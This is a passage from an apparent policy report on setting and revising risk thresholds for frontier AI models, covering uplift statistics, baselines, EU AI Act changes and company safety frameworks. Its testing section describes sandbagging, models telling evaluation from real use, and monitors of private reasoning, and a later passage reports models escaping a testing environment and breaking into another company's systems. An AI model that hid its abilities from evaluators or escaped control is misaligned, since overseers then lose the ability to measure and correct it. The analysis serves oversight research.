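| People per group | Mean uplift | 95% interval | Verdict using the mean | Verdict using the top of the interval |
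|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 points | -5 to 29 points | Below the limit | Still open |
| 200 | 12 points | 4 to 20 points | Below the limit | Below the limit |

If the developer uses the mean, the model passes in both studies, and it would still pass with only ten people. If the developer uses the top of the interval, the smaller study isn't enough to clear the model. Raman and colleagues say that when the interval overlaps the threshold, developers should do more work with a larger sample. In this example, about 82 people per group would be enough if the success rates stayed the same.

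The rules differ most for a model right at the limit. If the true uplift were exactly 25 points, the mean would fall below the limit in about half of all studies, but the top of the interval would fall below it in only about one in 40. The stricter rule also gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger study, because uncertainty counts against the developer. However, it will hold back some harmless models whenever large studies are impractical.

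A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a model gives no uplift, though it is often read that way. The smaller study's interval includes both zero and 29 points, so the study is compatible with no effect and with one above the limit. In the larger study, the uplift is clearly real and clearly below the limit. Raman and colleagues oppose setting thresholds at "anything detectable" because that would punish developers for running sensitive tests. They would treat a small uplift as a reason to investigate further.

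The laboratory study shows how much the choice of rule can matter. By the same formula, the interval for completing the whole sequence runs from about -9 to 6 points, well below a 25-point limit. The interval for growing cells runs from about -2 to 29 points, which includes the limit, so under the stricter rule the result for that task is inconclusive even with 153 people in the study.

### The recommended thresholds

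The 25-point limit is one of Raman and colleagues' own recommendations. They propose thresholds in eight areas.

| Area | A risk becomes intolerable when the model |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Is substantially more useful than sources such as the internet and technical manuals |
| Cyberattacks | Helps create new or highly sophisticated attacks, changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop, or exposes new kinds of target |
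| Autonomy | Can copy itself or escape, carries out critical steps in improving models, substantially speeds up sensitive research, or can help develop autonomous weapons |
| Manipulation | Makes fraud more effective than existing techniques do, or spreads misinformation that causes immediate, severe harm |
| Deception | Can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety |
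| Toxic content | Produces illegal content on request, or has a strong link to large-scale violence or human rights violations |
| Discrimination | Exceeds accepted industry limits on bias and produces substantially unequal outcomes |
| Socioeconomic disruption | Can displace many workers without adequate support, leaving large groups impoverished |

Raman and colleagues want thresholds to be specific enough that different evaluators would reach the same verdict. Most of these thresholds aren't that specific, because words such as "substantially" leave too much room for judgment. The researchers acknowledge that developers and regulators need to add numbers, and they attempt this for weapons and deception in their case studies.

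For weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it does any of the following at any relevant stage of an attack:

- raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points
- raises the accuracy, completeness or similar quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale
- takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert level, if that is an improvement of at least 10 points

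The third rule is for tests that compare non-experts with experts. A model crosses the threshold if it raises non-experts' scores at least halfway to the experts' score and the rise is large enough. If non-experts score 20 and experts score 60, a model that raises non-experts to 40 crosses the threshold. If experts score only 35, halfway is a rise of 7.5 points, which is too small to count.

Raman and colleagues describe their thresholds as conservative, but the 25-point limit can allow a large increase in risk. In the previous section's invented example, an attacker without AI completed each of five stages 15.8% of the time, for an overall chance of about 1 in 10,000. Suppose a model raises the chance at every stage by just under 25 points, to 40.8%. The overall chance is then 0.408^5, or about 1.1%, which is more than a hundred times higher even though the model is below the limit at every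 stage. The stages of a real attack would vary in difficulty and would not be independent, but the example shows why a developer should also set a limit on the combined effect.

In the misinformation case study, Raman and colleagues cite a US requirement that emergency injectors be 99.99% reliable with 95% confidence, and equate this with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. But 99.99% reliability means a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, so one of the two figures is wrong by a factor of ten. If no injectors failed, a manufacturer would need to test about 30,000 of them to show 99.99% reliability with 95% confidence, and about 300,000 to show a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence. Raman and colleagues also cite a more ordinary standard for medical devices, 95% reliability with 95% confidence, which takes only 59 successful tests.

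For misinformation, Raman and colleagues recommend combining estimates of how often a model is wrong, how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and how far its output spreads. They don't set a single number, and they recommend stricter limits for uses such as medical diagnosis. An error rate that is intolerable there could be acceptable in a product that answers questions about house plants, where a wrong answer does little damage.

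### What to compare the model with

Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on the baseline. In the example above, 18% of people succeeded without AI. Suppose 26% succeed with the best model that the developer already sells, and 29% with a competitor's model. The new model, at 30%, then adds 12 percentage points compared with no AI, 4 compared with the developer's existing model and 1 compared with the competitor's. With a limit of 10 points, it crosses the threshold only in the comparison without AI.

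*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) found that developers are inconsistent in saying which baseline they use when they report marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. If developers use post-AI baselines, each new model can appear to add little risk while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

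Suppose each new model raises the success rate by 12 points over the last one, and the limit is again 25 points.

| | Success rate | Rise over the previous model | Rise over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 18% | – | – |
| First model | 30% | 12 points | 12 points |
| Second model | 42% | 12 points | 24 points |
| Third model | 54% | 12 points | 36 points |

The third model crosses the limit if it is compared with having no AI, but no model crosses it if each is compared only with its predecessor. Raman and colleagues consider this a particular problem for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A company can withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall an open one, so each open release permanently raises the baseline for the next.

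Comparing a model with competitors' models is also difficult because a developer has to judge models it didn't build. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks considered competitors' models in some way. To justify weaker safeguards on this basis, a company would have to show that the other model has the dangerous ability, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching them wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. Companies often lack the information for the first two judgments.

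The third judgment depends on the type of harm. A terrorist who already has a dangerous model may gain little from a second. But Williams and colleagues point out that some attackers don't know which model is the most dangerous or find it hard to switch, and that others could combine two models with different strengths. The risk of accidents, such as harmful health advice, grows with the number of people exposed. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

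They also doubt that other industries would accept the argument. An airline couldn't expect a regulator to relax its safety rules because a rival had killed more passengers. In asbestos cases, some courts have held each employer liable even though exposure at the other mines alone would have made the worker ill.

A company could report the increase over both kinds of baseline and use the pre-AI baseline for its thresholds. Alaga and Chen ask developers to at least state which baseline they use, and to be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

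A pre-AI baseline isn't always available. Murray and colleagues could estimate one for cybercrime, but they note that there is none for losing control of an AI system, because that risk doesn't exist without AI.

### What tests can miss

Testers may fail to elicit everything a model can do. In the computer-based biology study, the models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. An attacker who was better at using the model could get more uplift than the study measured. Raman and colleagues recommend giving red teams software tools, a version of the model that doesn't need to be tricked into answering, and the chance to train it further. Testers could still miss capabilities, because further training can fail for technical reasons and an advanced model might resist it.

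A model could also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the research institute MIRI, points out that other industries don't have this problem. A bridge, for example, can't behave differently because an engineer is inspecting it.

Raman and colleagues don't think methods for directly detecting deception by a model are mature enough for high-stakes decisions. Some researchers let a model write down its reasoning in a space it believes is private, but a more capable model might realise that they read it. Others compare what a model writes with its internal representation of what is true. Raman and colleagues suggest instead testing whether a model can tell evaluation from real use. Guessing would be right half the time, so they propose treating a model as an intolerable risk if it is right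 at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that its goals are safe.

The paper presents its 60% threshold as preliminary. The threshold needs at least a minimum test length, because a model that guessed at random would reach 60% about a quarter of the time on a 20-question test, but only about 3% of the time on a 100-question test. The paper also acknowledges the more serious problem that a model could recognise the test, deliberately answer at random and score about 50%. A reassuring result is therefore weakest as evidence about the models that should cause the most concern.

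Another limit is saturation, when models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark can no longer distinguish them. If one model scores 97% and its successor 98%, the successor might be slightly better or vastly better. The test then neither rules out a dangerous ability nor gives a clear warning of one.

A forum commenter, wunan, reported that an Anthropic system card (a document that accompanies a new model) described all of the company's tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. The card also reported that heavy users estimated their own speed-up at a median of twofold. Wunan doubted that figure because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

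METR (2026) raised similar doubts in May about an earlier Anthropic risk report. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions weren't detailed enough, and their framing may have affected the answers. Surveys, the obvious replacement when benchmarks stop working, therefore have serious problems too.

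Finally, a verdict can go out of date after release, when users add tools to a model or combine it with others. Raman and colleagues warn that testing each model alone can understate the risk, for example if one has expert knowledge of weapons and another is good at planning. Developers can test only some of the combinations that users will invent. They can also retest regularly and leave a buffer below the threshold, but Bengio and colleagues report that developers' frameworks differ on how often to test and how large the buffer should be.

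### Stricter safeguards before the verdict

Because these tests are so uncertain, a developer sometimes has to choose a tier before it knows whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic faced this choice in May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required models to meet numbered safety standards, and all its earlier models had come under AI Safety Level 2. Level 3 required stronger protection against sophisticated attackers without state backing and against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

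Anthropic applied the Level 3 standard to Claude Opus 4 although it hadn't determined whether the model needed it. It had ruled out a need for the level above. Its policy required stricter safeguards for a model that had reached a threshold or that Anthropic hadn't yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. This is much like the rule that uses the top of the confidence interval, because uncertainty leads to stricter treatment under both. Anthropic released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, under Level 2.

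Anthropic could act early because it had already started to prepare. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model didn't need the stricter standard, but the company expected that one of its next models might. The new safeguards included automatic filters on questions and answers about weapons, a reward programme for people who found ways around them, and more than 100 security controls. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the model.

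Caution also had fairly small drawbacks, because the filters covered a narrow set of topics, needed only moderate extra computing power and blocked legitimate questions only occasionally. Anthropic could also relax them if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. A developer would find it much harder to take the same approach if the higher tier required it to stop development.

### A threshold met on expectation

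Anthropic's decision in November 2026 concerned its threshold for automated research. One version of this threshold is a doubling in the speed of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

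METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

Using an index that combines results from many benchmarks, METR's main analysis estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed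 that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

The estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of 2, but the top of the interval is far above it, so the result depends on which decision rule is used. A company that used the estimate alone could say it hadn't crossed the threshold, while one that used the top of the interval couldn't rule out having crossed it. Even a much narrower interval might not be enough to decide, because the threshold also requires a judgment about what caused the acceleration and whether it is likely to continue.

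On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies if the acceleration is observed or expected.

Counting expectations makes sense for a threshold meant to give early warning, because a company that waited until its measurements clearly showed a doubling might have little time left to prepare. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a test result, and the company decides when its expectation is strong enough. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that it hadn't exceeded a factor of two, though it privately thought it plausible that it had. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated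 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The public also can't see much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. It had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether important findings depended on the missing material.

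That is a legitimate reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could add to the very risk that METR was assessing. But it leaves outsiders dependent on METR's judgment, and METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The stakes are high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from the assessment that a simple extrapolation could put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see what is missing, but not whether it supports such a forecast.

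## How tiers are revised when risks change

The tests in the previous section compare a model with a threshold set earlier. That threshold can become outdated as models improve, criminals find new uses for them, or evidence of harm builds up. How quickly a regulator or company can revise it depends mostly on who has to agree to the change.

### The EU's powers and review dates

New legislation can change anything in the AI Act, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree. The Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. The 2026 amendments took a little over eight months. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission proposed them on 19 November 2025 and they took effect on 27 July 2026.

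The Commission can instead change a few parts of the Act through a delegated act, a binding rule that the law empowers it to make. It can use one to change parts such as the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the compute threshold for systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). Parliament and the Council have three months to object after the Commission adopts a delegated act, and either can extend this period by another three.

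Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may add a use to the high-risk list only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. It may remove a use only if that use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection. The Commission could therefore add a new use of AI in schools within months, but it couldn't add companion chatbots, however strong the evidence that they harm lonely people, because they don't fit any of the eight areas.

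Article 51(3) requires the Commission to revise the compute threshold (it "shall adopt" delegated acts), but only when a change is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. In practice, the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess every year whether the Annex III list of high-risk systems and the prohibited practices need to change. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must consider whether to add new areas to Annex III or change the transparency duties. It must also review the entire Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission can amend the high-risk list by itself after a yearly review, but a new ban requires legislation.

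| Route | Who has to agree | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| New legislation | Parliament and the Council | Eight months for the 2026 amendments, over three years for the original Act |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Preparation, then three to six months for objections |
| Designation of one model | The Commission | No waiting period for objections |
| Guidance | The Commission | Months, including consultation |
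| A company's own policy | The company's leaders | Potentially days |

The Commission can't close every gap with its faster powers, such as designating a model or editing a list. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that enforcement was unclear in this case because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Commission can't use those faster powers to remove that exemption.

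### Changing a tier through guidance

Guidance can move a system into or out of a tier without any change to the legal text. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026 after a legal deadline of 2 February, specify many boundaries that the Act leaves undefined. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives examples from recruitment. A tool that writes a job description from qualifications a human has chosen could be exempt, but one that decides which qualifications the job requires would be high-risk. A tool that checks job adverts for discriminatory wording would not be high-risk at all.

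The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing" people, objects, places or events. According to Mayer Brown, under the final transparency guidelines, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, content may also qualify if it shows something that could exist, even if it never did. A company that publishes a realistic video of an invented flood might therefore have to label it. The guidelines came out less than two weeks before the labelling duty began to apply.

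The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models aren't binding, but its *General FAQ* says the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A company that disagrees with the guidelines has to risk an investigation to find out whether it is right, so most companies will probably follow them. This makes guidance a fast way to adapt a tier, but it is subject to less democratic control than a delegated act because neither Parliament nor the Council can veto it.

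### How nudification tools reached the top tier

AI "nudification" tools turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic fake nude. They are the first addition EU lawmakers have made to the AI Act's prohibited practices since it took effect.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | The news site Motherboard reports on DeepNude, an app that undresses women in photographs. Its makers withdraw it within days, but copies spread. |
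| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act, with no ban on such tools |
| September 2023 | Girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discover that classmates have been sharing AI-made nude images of them |
| August 2024 | The AI Act takes effect and treats deepfakes as a matter for transparency duties |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes amendments to the Act, again with no ban |
| Around New Year 2026 | Users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generate sexualised images of real women and children on a large scale |
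| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the amendments, now including the ban |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments take effect |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies |

The ban on tools like DeepNude began to apply almost seven and a half years after DeepNude appeared and about 11 months after the Grok scandal. Most of the delay came before any lawmaker had put a ban in a bill. The yearly review of prohibited practices didn't shorten it, since the Commission's proposal came 15 months after the Act took effect and still left these tools out. In the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, lawmakers justify the ban by citing the "widespread use" of such systems since the Act's adoption, but many people had already been harmed by the time their use was that widespread.

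The last stage was also unusually quick because lawmakers could add the ban to an existing bill. That bill amended the Act to postpone the high-risk duties, and lawmakers had to finish it before those duties began in August. The European Parliament approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Without such a bill, supporters of a ban would first have had to persuade the Commission to propose one.

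The victims had some legal protection in the meantime. Data protection law and national criminal law covered some cases, and a 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to make it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent, although they have until June 2027 to comply. The ban adds duties for the companies that make the tools, which can stop many images from being made.

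This case was also easier than most because the victims could be identified, the harm was obvious, and banning the tools meant losing almost nothing of value. A risk such as AI-assisted biological weapons has no identifiable victims, and the models that create it have many valuable uses. If lawmakers waited for comparable evidence of that risk, they might not get it until an attack had happened.

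### The line at 10^25

The compute threshold for systemic risk hasn't changed since lawmakers set it, although few people defend the exact figure. When the Code of Practice came out in July 2025, the experts who chaired its drafting warned that the threshold would soon cover many models that weren't among the most advanced. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they suggested that the Commission could update the figure, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest their classification, add thresholds that measure something other than compute, or announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

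*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were also pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its broader simplification of digital rules.

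According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but put the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. It appears to have made no decision since then, and the threshold was still 10^25 when the Commission gained the power to fine providers in August. The Commission says publicly that it monitors developments and may adjust the threshold or add others.

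Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold depends on its purpose, as explained in the section on training compute. At the rates of progress given there, a threshold that singled out the most advanced models in June 2024, when lawmakers adopted the Act, would now have to be between 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26. One that caught a fixed level of ability would have to be roughly 7 × 10^23. France and Germany's call for a higher threshold makes sense only if the aim is to single out the most advanced models.

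There is a reasonable case for keeping the current threshold. Developers plan large training runs in advance and benefit from a stable rule. A threshold that is too low mostly creates extra work, because the provider of an unremarkable model can still argue for an exemption, while one that is too high could leave a dangerous model without the extra systemic-risk duties until the Commission noticed it.

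But the extra work also affects safety. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to Uuk's summary. The Code's chairs wanted 100. If dozens of models exceed the threshold, exemption requests for ordinary models may take staff time away from the riskiest ones. A faster way to contest the presumption would save some of that time without requiring a decision on which purpose the threshold should serve, so it seems the best of the chairs' suggestions to start with.

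Procedure isn't the main reason for the slow pace. The objection period for a delegated act is at most six months, and 17 months have passed since the chairs' warning. The Commission could have changed the threshold on its own authority at any point in that time. The nudification ban became law first, even though it needed approval from two other institutions.

### Why lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties

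The duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect six days before that date postponed them by 16 months, and postponed the duties for systems in regulated products by 12 months.

According to the amending regulation, compliance had become more burdensome than lawmakers expected because the technical standards and many of the national authorities and assessment bodies weren't ready. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to European Parliament Research. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, two months after companies would have needed it.

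On a favourable reading, the postponement gave time for necessary preparation. Without a harmonised standard, a small company has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight means, and might have to redo the work once the standard comes out. The problem is worse for products that need an outside assessment, because a shortage of qualified assessors could keep a safe product off the market.

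Critics see the delay as a loss of protection. The stated reasons for it give no indication that hiring or credit tools had become less risky. Uuk's newsletter also cites reporting that fears about competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation, so the missing standards may not have been the only motive. The loss can last much longer than 16 months, because systems marketed before the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Each month of delay therefore adds more systems that may never have to comply.

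The rules for general-purpose models weaken the argument that duties have to wait for standards. The duties for these models began on schedule in August 2025, although by October 2026 the Commission still hadn't requested the relevant standards. Providers could use the Code of Practice instead, but following it doesn't give them the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. This approach is harder to copy for high-risk systems, because far more companies make them, many of them small. Still, temporary guidance for the most familiar uses, such as recruitment, might have allowed some duties to start on time.

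The case for delay is therefore strongest for products that need outside assessment, and weaker for listed uses, where most providers check their own compliance. The new dates also don't guarantee that the standards will be ready. The Commission had proposed to start the duties after confirming that adequate support was available, with final deadlines that would apply regardless. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which give companies and the public more certainty. But if most standards are still missing in late 2027, lawmakers will face the same choice again, and Raposo's complaint that the EU only bought itself time will be hard to answer.

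### Forecasting the next tier

The nudification ban and the postponement were both reactions, whereas the Code of Practice is meant to make developers of the most advanced models plan revisions in advance. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must justify its estimate of when a model will pass the highest risk tier reached so far, including the estimate's assumptions and uncertainties, and broadly describe the safeguards each tier would require.

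A forecast of when a model will reach the next tier is most useful when a company compares it with the time it needs to prepare that tier's safeguards. Suppose a developer estimates a 20% chance that its model will reach the next tier within six months and a 50% chance within 12 months, and needs nine months to build the required security. If the chance rises steadily between those dates, there is about a 35% chance that the model will reach the tier before the security is ready. Even if the developer starts work now, it may have to hold the model back. Without the forecast, it might not start until a test result required it to.

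Signatories may also draw on forecasts they produce with other providers, and they discussed pooled forecasts in March 2026. Pooling can cancel out some individual errors and lets a company contribute without publishing its own plans, but it doesn't help with errors that all the companies share. If every developer underestimates how much AI will speed up its research, for instance, the average forecast will be too late. Developers also have a common interest in late forecasts, which make strict safeguards seem less urgent.

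Measure 1.3 requires signatories to keep their frameworks up to date. After putting a model on the market, a signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework no longer works or is not being followed. Such reasons include a serious incident, a near miss, a change in how the signatory develops models, and safeguards that have become less effective. In the assessment, the signatory must look 12 months ahead and list any cases in which it did not follow the framework.

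Each update to a company's framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. These rules make it harder to change a threshold quietly, but they don't prevent a company from loosening one. The main limit is that the framework must remain at least "state-of-the-art". A company that fell far behind its competitors would struggle to meet this standard, but if all the leading companies loosened the same threshold, the standard might loosen too.

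### How companies have revised their frameworks

Companies have often revised their frameworks, both adding and removing risks. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, had tiers for persuasion and for nuclear and radiological weapons. The April 2025 version moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research and dropped persuasion as a category because, according to OpenAI, it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. A company can therefore remove a risk from its tiers without any evidence that the risk has become smaller. The EU later published its Code, which requires signatories to have a tier for harmful manipulation, and in September 2025 Google DeepMind added a critical level for that risk.

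The April 2025 version also introduced the clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Unlike an improvised change, a revision rule written in advance lets outsiders know the conditions and object if OpenAI doesn't meet them. But the clause also gives the least careful competitor some influence over when OpenAI's safeguards change.

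In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its Level 3 safeguards, Anthropic slightly narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle the model's parameters. Anthropic disclosed the change, and there is a plausible technical reason for it, because stopping a skilled employee from stealing a model is much harder than stopping an outsider. But the company had set the stricter standard before it needed to meet it, and relaxed it just before the standard first applied to a released model.

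The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its original commitment to pause. Its current promises to delay depend partly on what competitors do. The new policy also added duties, such as regular risk reports, so it wasn't weaker in every respect. Anthropic had published four more numbered versions by July.

Companies can also revise their frameworks too slowly. In August 2026, OpenAI was already treating Astra as possibly Critical but was still rewriting its framework, so staff had to apply a policy that the company thought needed replacing.

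### Adapting a line or moving it out of the way

Some early thresholds were bound to be wrong because companies wrote them before anyone had tested models with the relevant abilities. A threshold should change if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it, or if it catches harmless models. If companies could never loosen a rule, they would also have a reason to write vague or lenient rules from the start.

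A company learns most about a threshold when one of its models gets close to it, which is also when the company has the most to gain from moving it. Justified and self-serving revisions therefore tend to happen at the same time. To tell them apart, outsiders can look for new evidence about the risk itself. A study showing that a certain ability helps attackers less than expected would be a good reason to raise a threshold. The difficulty of meeting a standard, or a competitor's lead, is a different kind of reason, because neither changes the danger to the public.

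By that test, Anthropic's change to its insider rule and the EU's postponement look alike. Both relaxed a requirement shortly before it would have applied, mainly because the people in charge or others weren't ready to meet it. But the EU's decision went through eight months of public debate and votes in two institutions, while a company can approve its own change internally. A lack of readiness can be a legitimate reason for delay, but someone other than the unready party should judge whether the delay is worth the risk.

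Companies could adopt some of this separation. They could tighten rules immediately but apply looser ones only after a waiting period, and judge any model already in training by the older version. They could also ask an outside reviewer to assess the stated reason for a change before it takes effect. A three-month wait would be a small burden for a company correcting a threshold that no current model had reached. The burden would be much greater if the release of a finished model depended on the change, but outsiders would then have the most reason to want time to examine it.

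## Who decides which risks are intolerable

An outside reviewer can check a company's reasons for moving a threshold, but someone must first set it. For the most advanced models, developers have mostly done this, under promises that companies and governments made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### The Seoul promises

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Companies also had to explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and take input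 from trusted outsiders such as their home governments. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which risks would be "severe" without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the French summit. Their two examples of dangerous abilities were evading human oversight and helping non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons. China took part in the summit but didn't sign the statement.

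Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they wouldn't release a model, while countries would set the thresholds at which risks become severe.

### What each side has delivered

Ten of the 16 companies appear to have published a framework of the kind they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists four that had not: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The list is undated, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in July that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still lacked a full framework.

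The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, had seven experts grade nine companies. It concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on competitors. It found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model. It also couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement.

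The promised explanations also often lack detail. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for one of its levels. Anthropic instead kept a list of worrying weapons-related abilities and shared it only with selected organisations.

The companies have not clearly broken their word. The Seoul text allows their approaches to "evolve" as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly, and Anthropic did explain why it replaced its commitment to pause. But a promise not to build a model under certain conditions constrains a company much less if the company can rewrite the conditions.

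Governments have delivered less of what they jointly promised. They do not seem to have agreed on a set of thresholds at the French summit or since. In August 2025, Schuett and colleagues still found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them. Some governments have acted separately, but the EU Code names risks and leaves each provider to decide how much of each is acceptable.

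In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department cited national security and used an export-control directive to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release. A government with enough legal power can therefore intervene without an agreed threshold, but developers then have little way of knowing in advance which model it will stop next.

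### Two meanings of "intolerable"

Under the Seoul commitments, a risk is intolerable unless the company reduces it enough. Others use the word for risks that nobody should take, whatever the safeguards. Schuett and colleagues call this stricter kind of threshold a red line, which they define as a model capability that is unacceptable regardless of mitigations. They note that others use "red line" differently.

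One well-known set of red lines came from Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in March 2024. As Schuett and colleagues summarise them, the scientists would rule out any AI system that:

- can replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly agree to this and assist
- acts to gain undue power or influence
- gives people substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction
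- can carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines

Whether OpenAI's release of Astra was acceptable depends on which meaning is used. Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, but releasing it was consistent with the Seoul meaning if the extra protections were good enough. An absolute ban on models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks by themselves would probably have required OpenAI to stop, however good the protections were.

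Treating a risk as intolerable only until safeguards are adequate gives developers a reason to invest in them, and lets the public have a useful model once it is safe enough. But whether a model is safe enough is always open to argument, and the developer usually has the most evidence and the most to gain. Banning models that have a certain ability avoids that argument, but it also rules out models whose safeguards would have worked, and it still requires a test for whether a model has the ability.

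### The comparison with weapons bans

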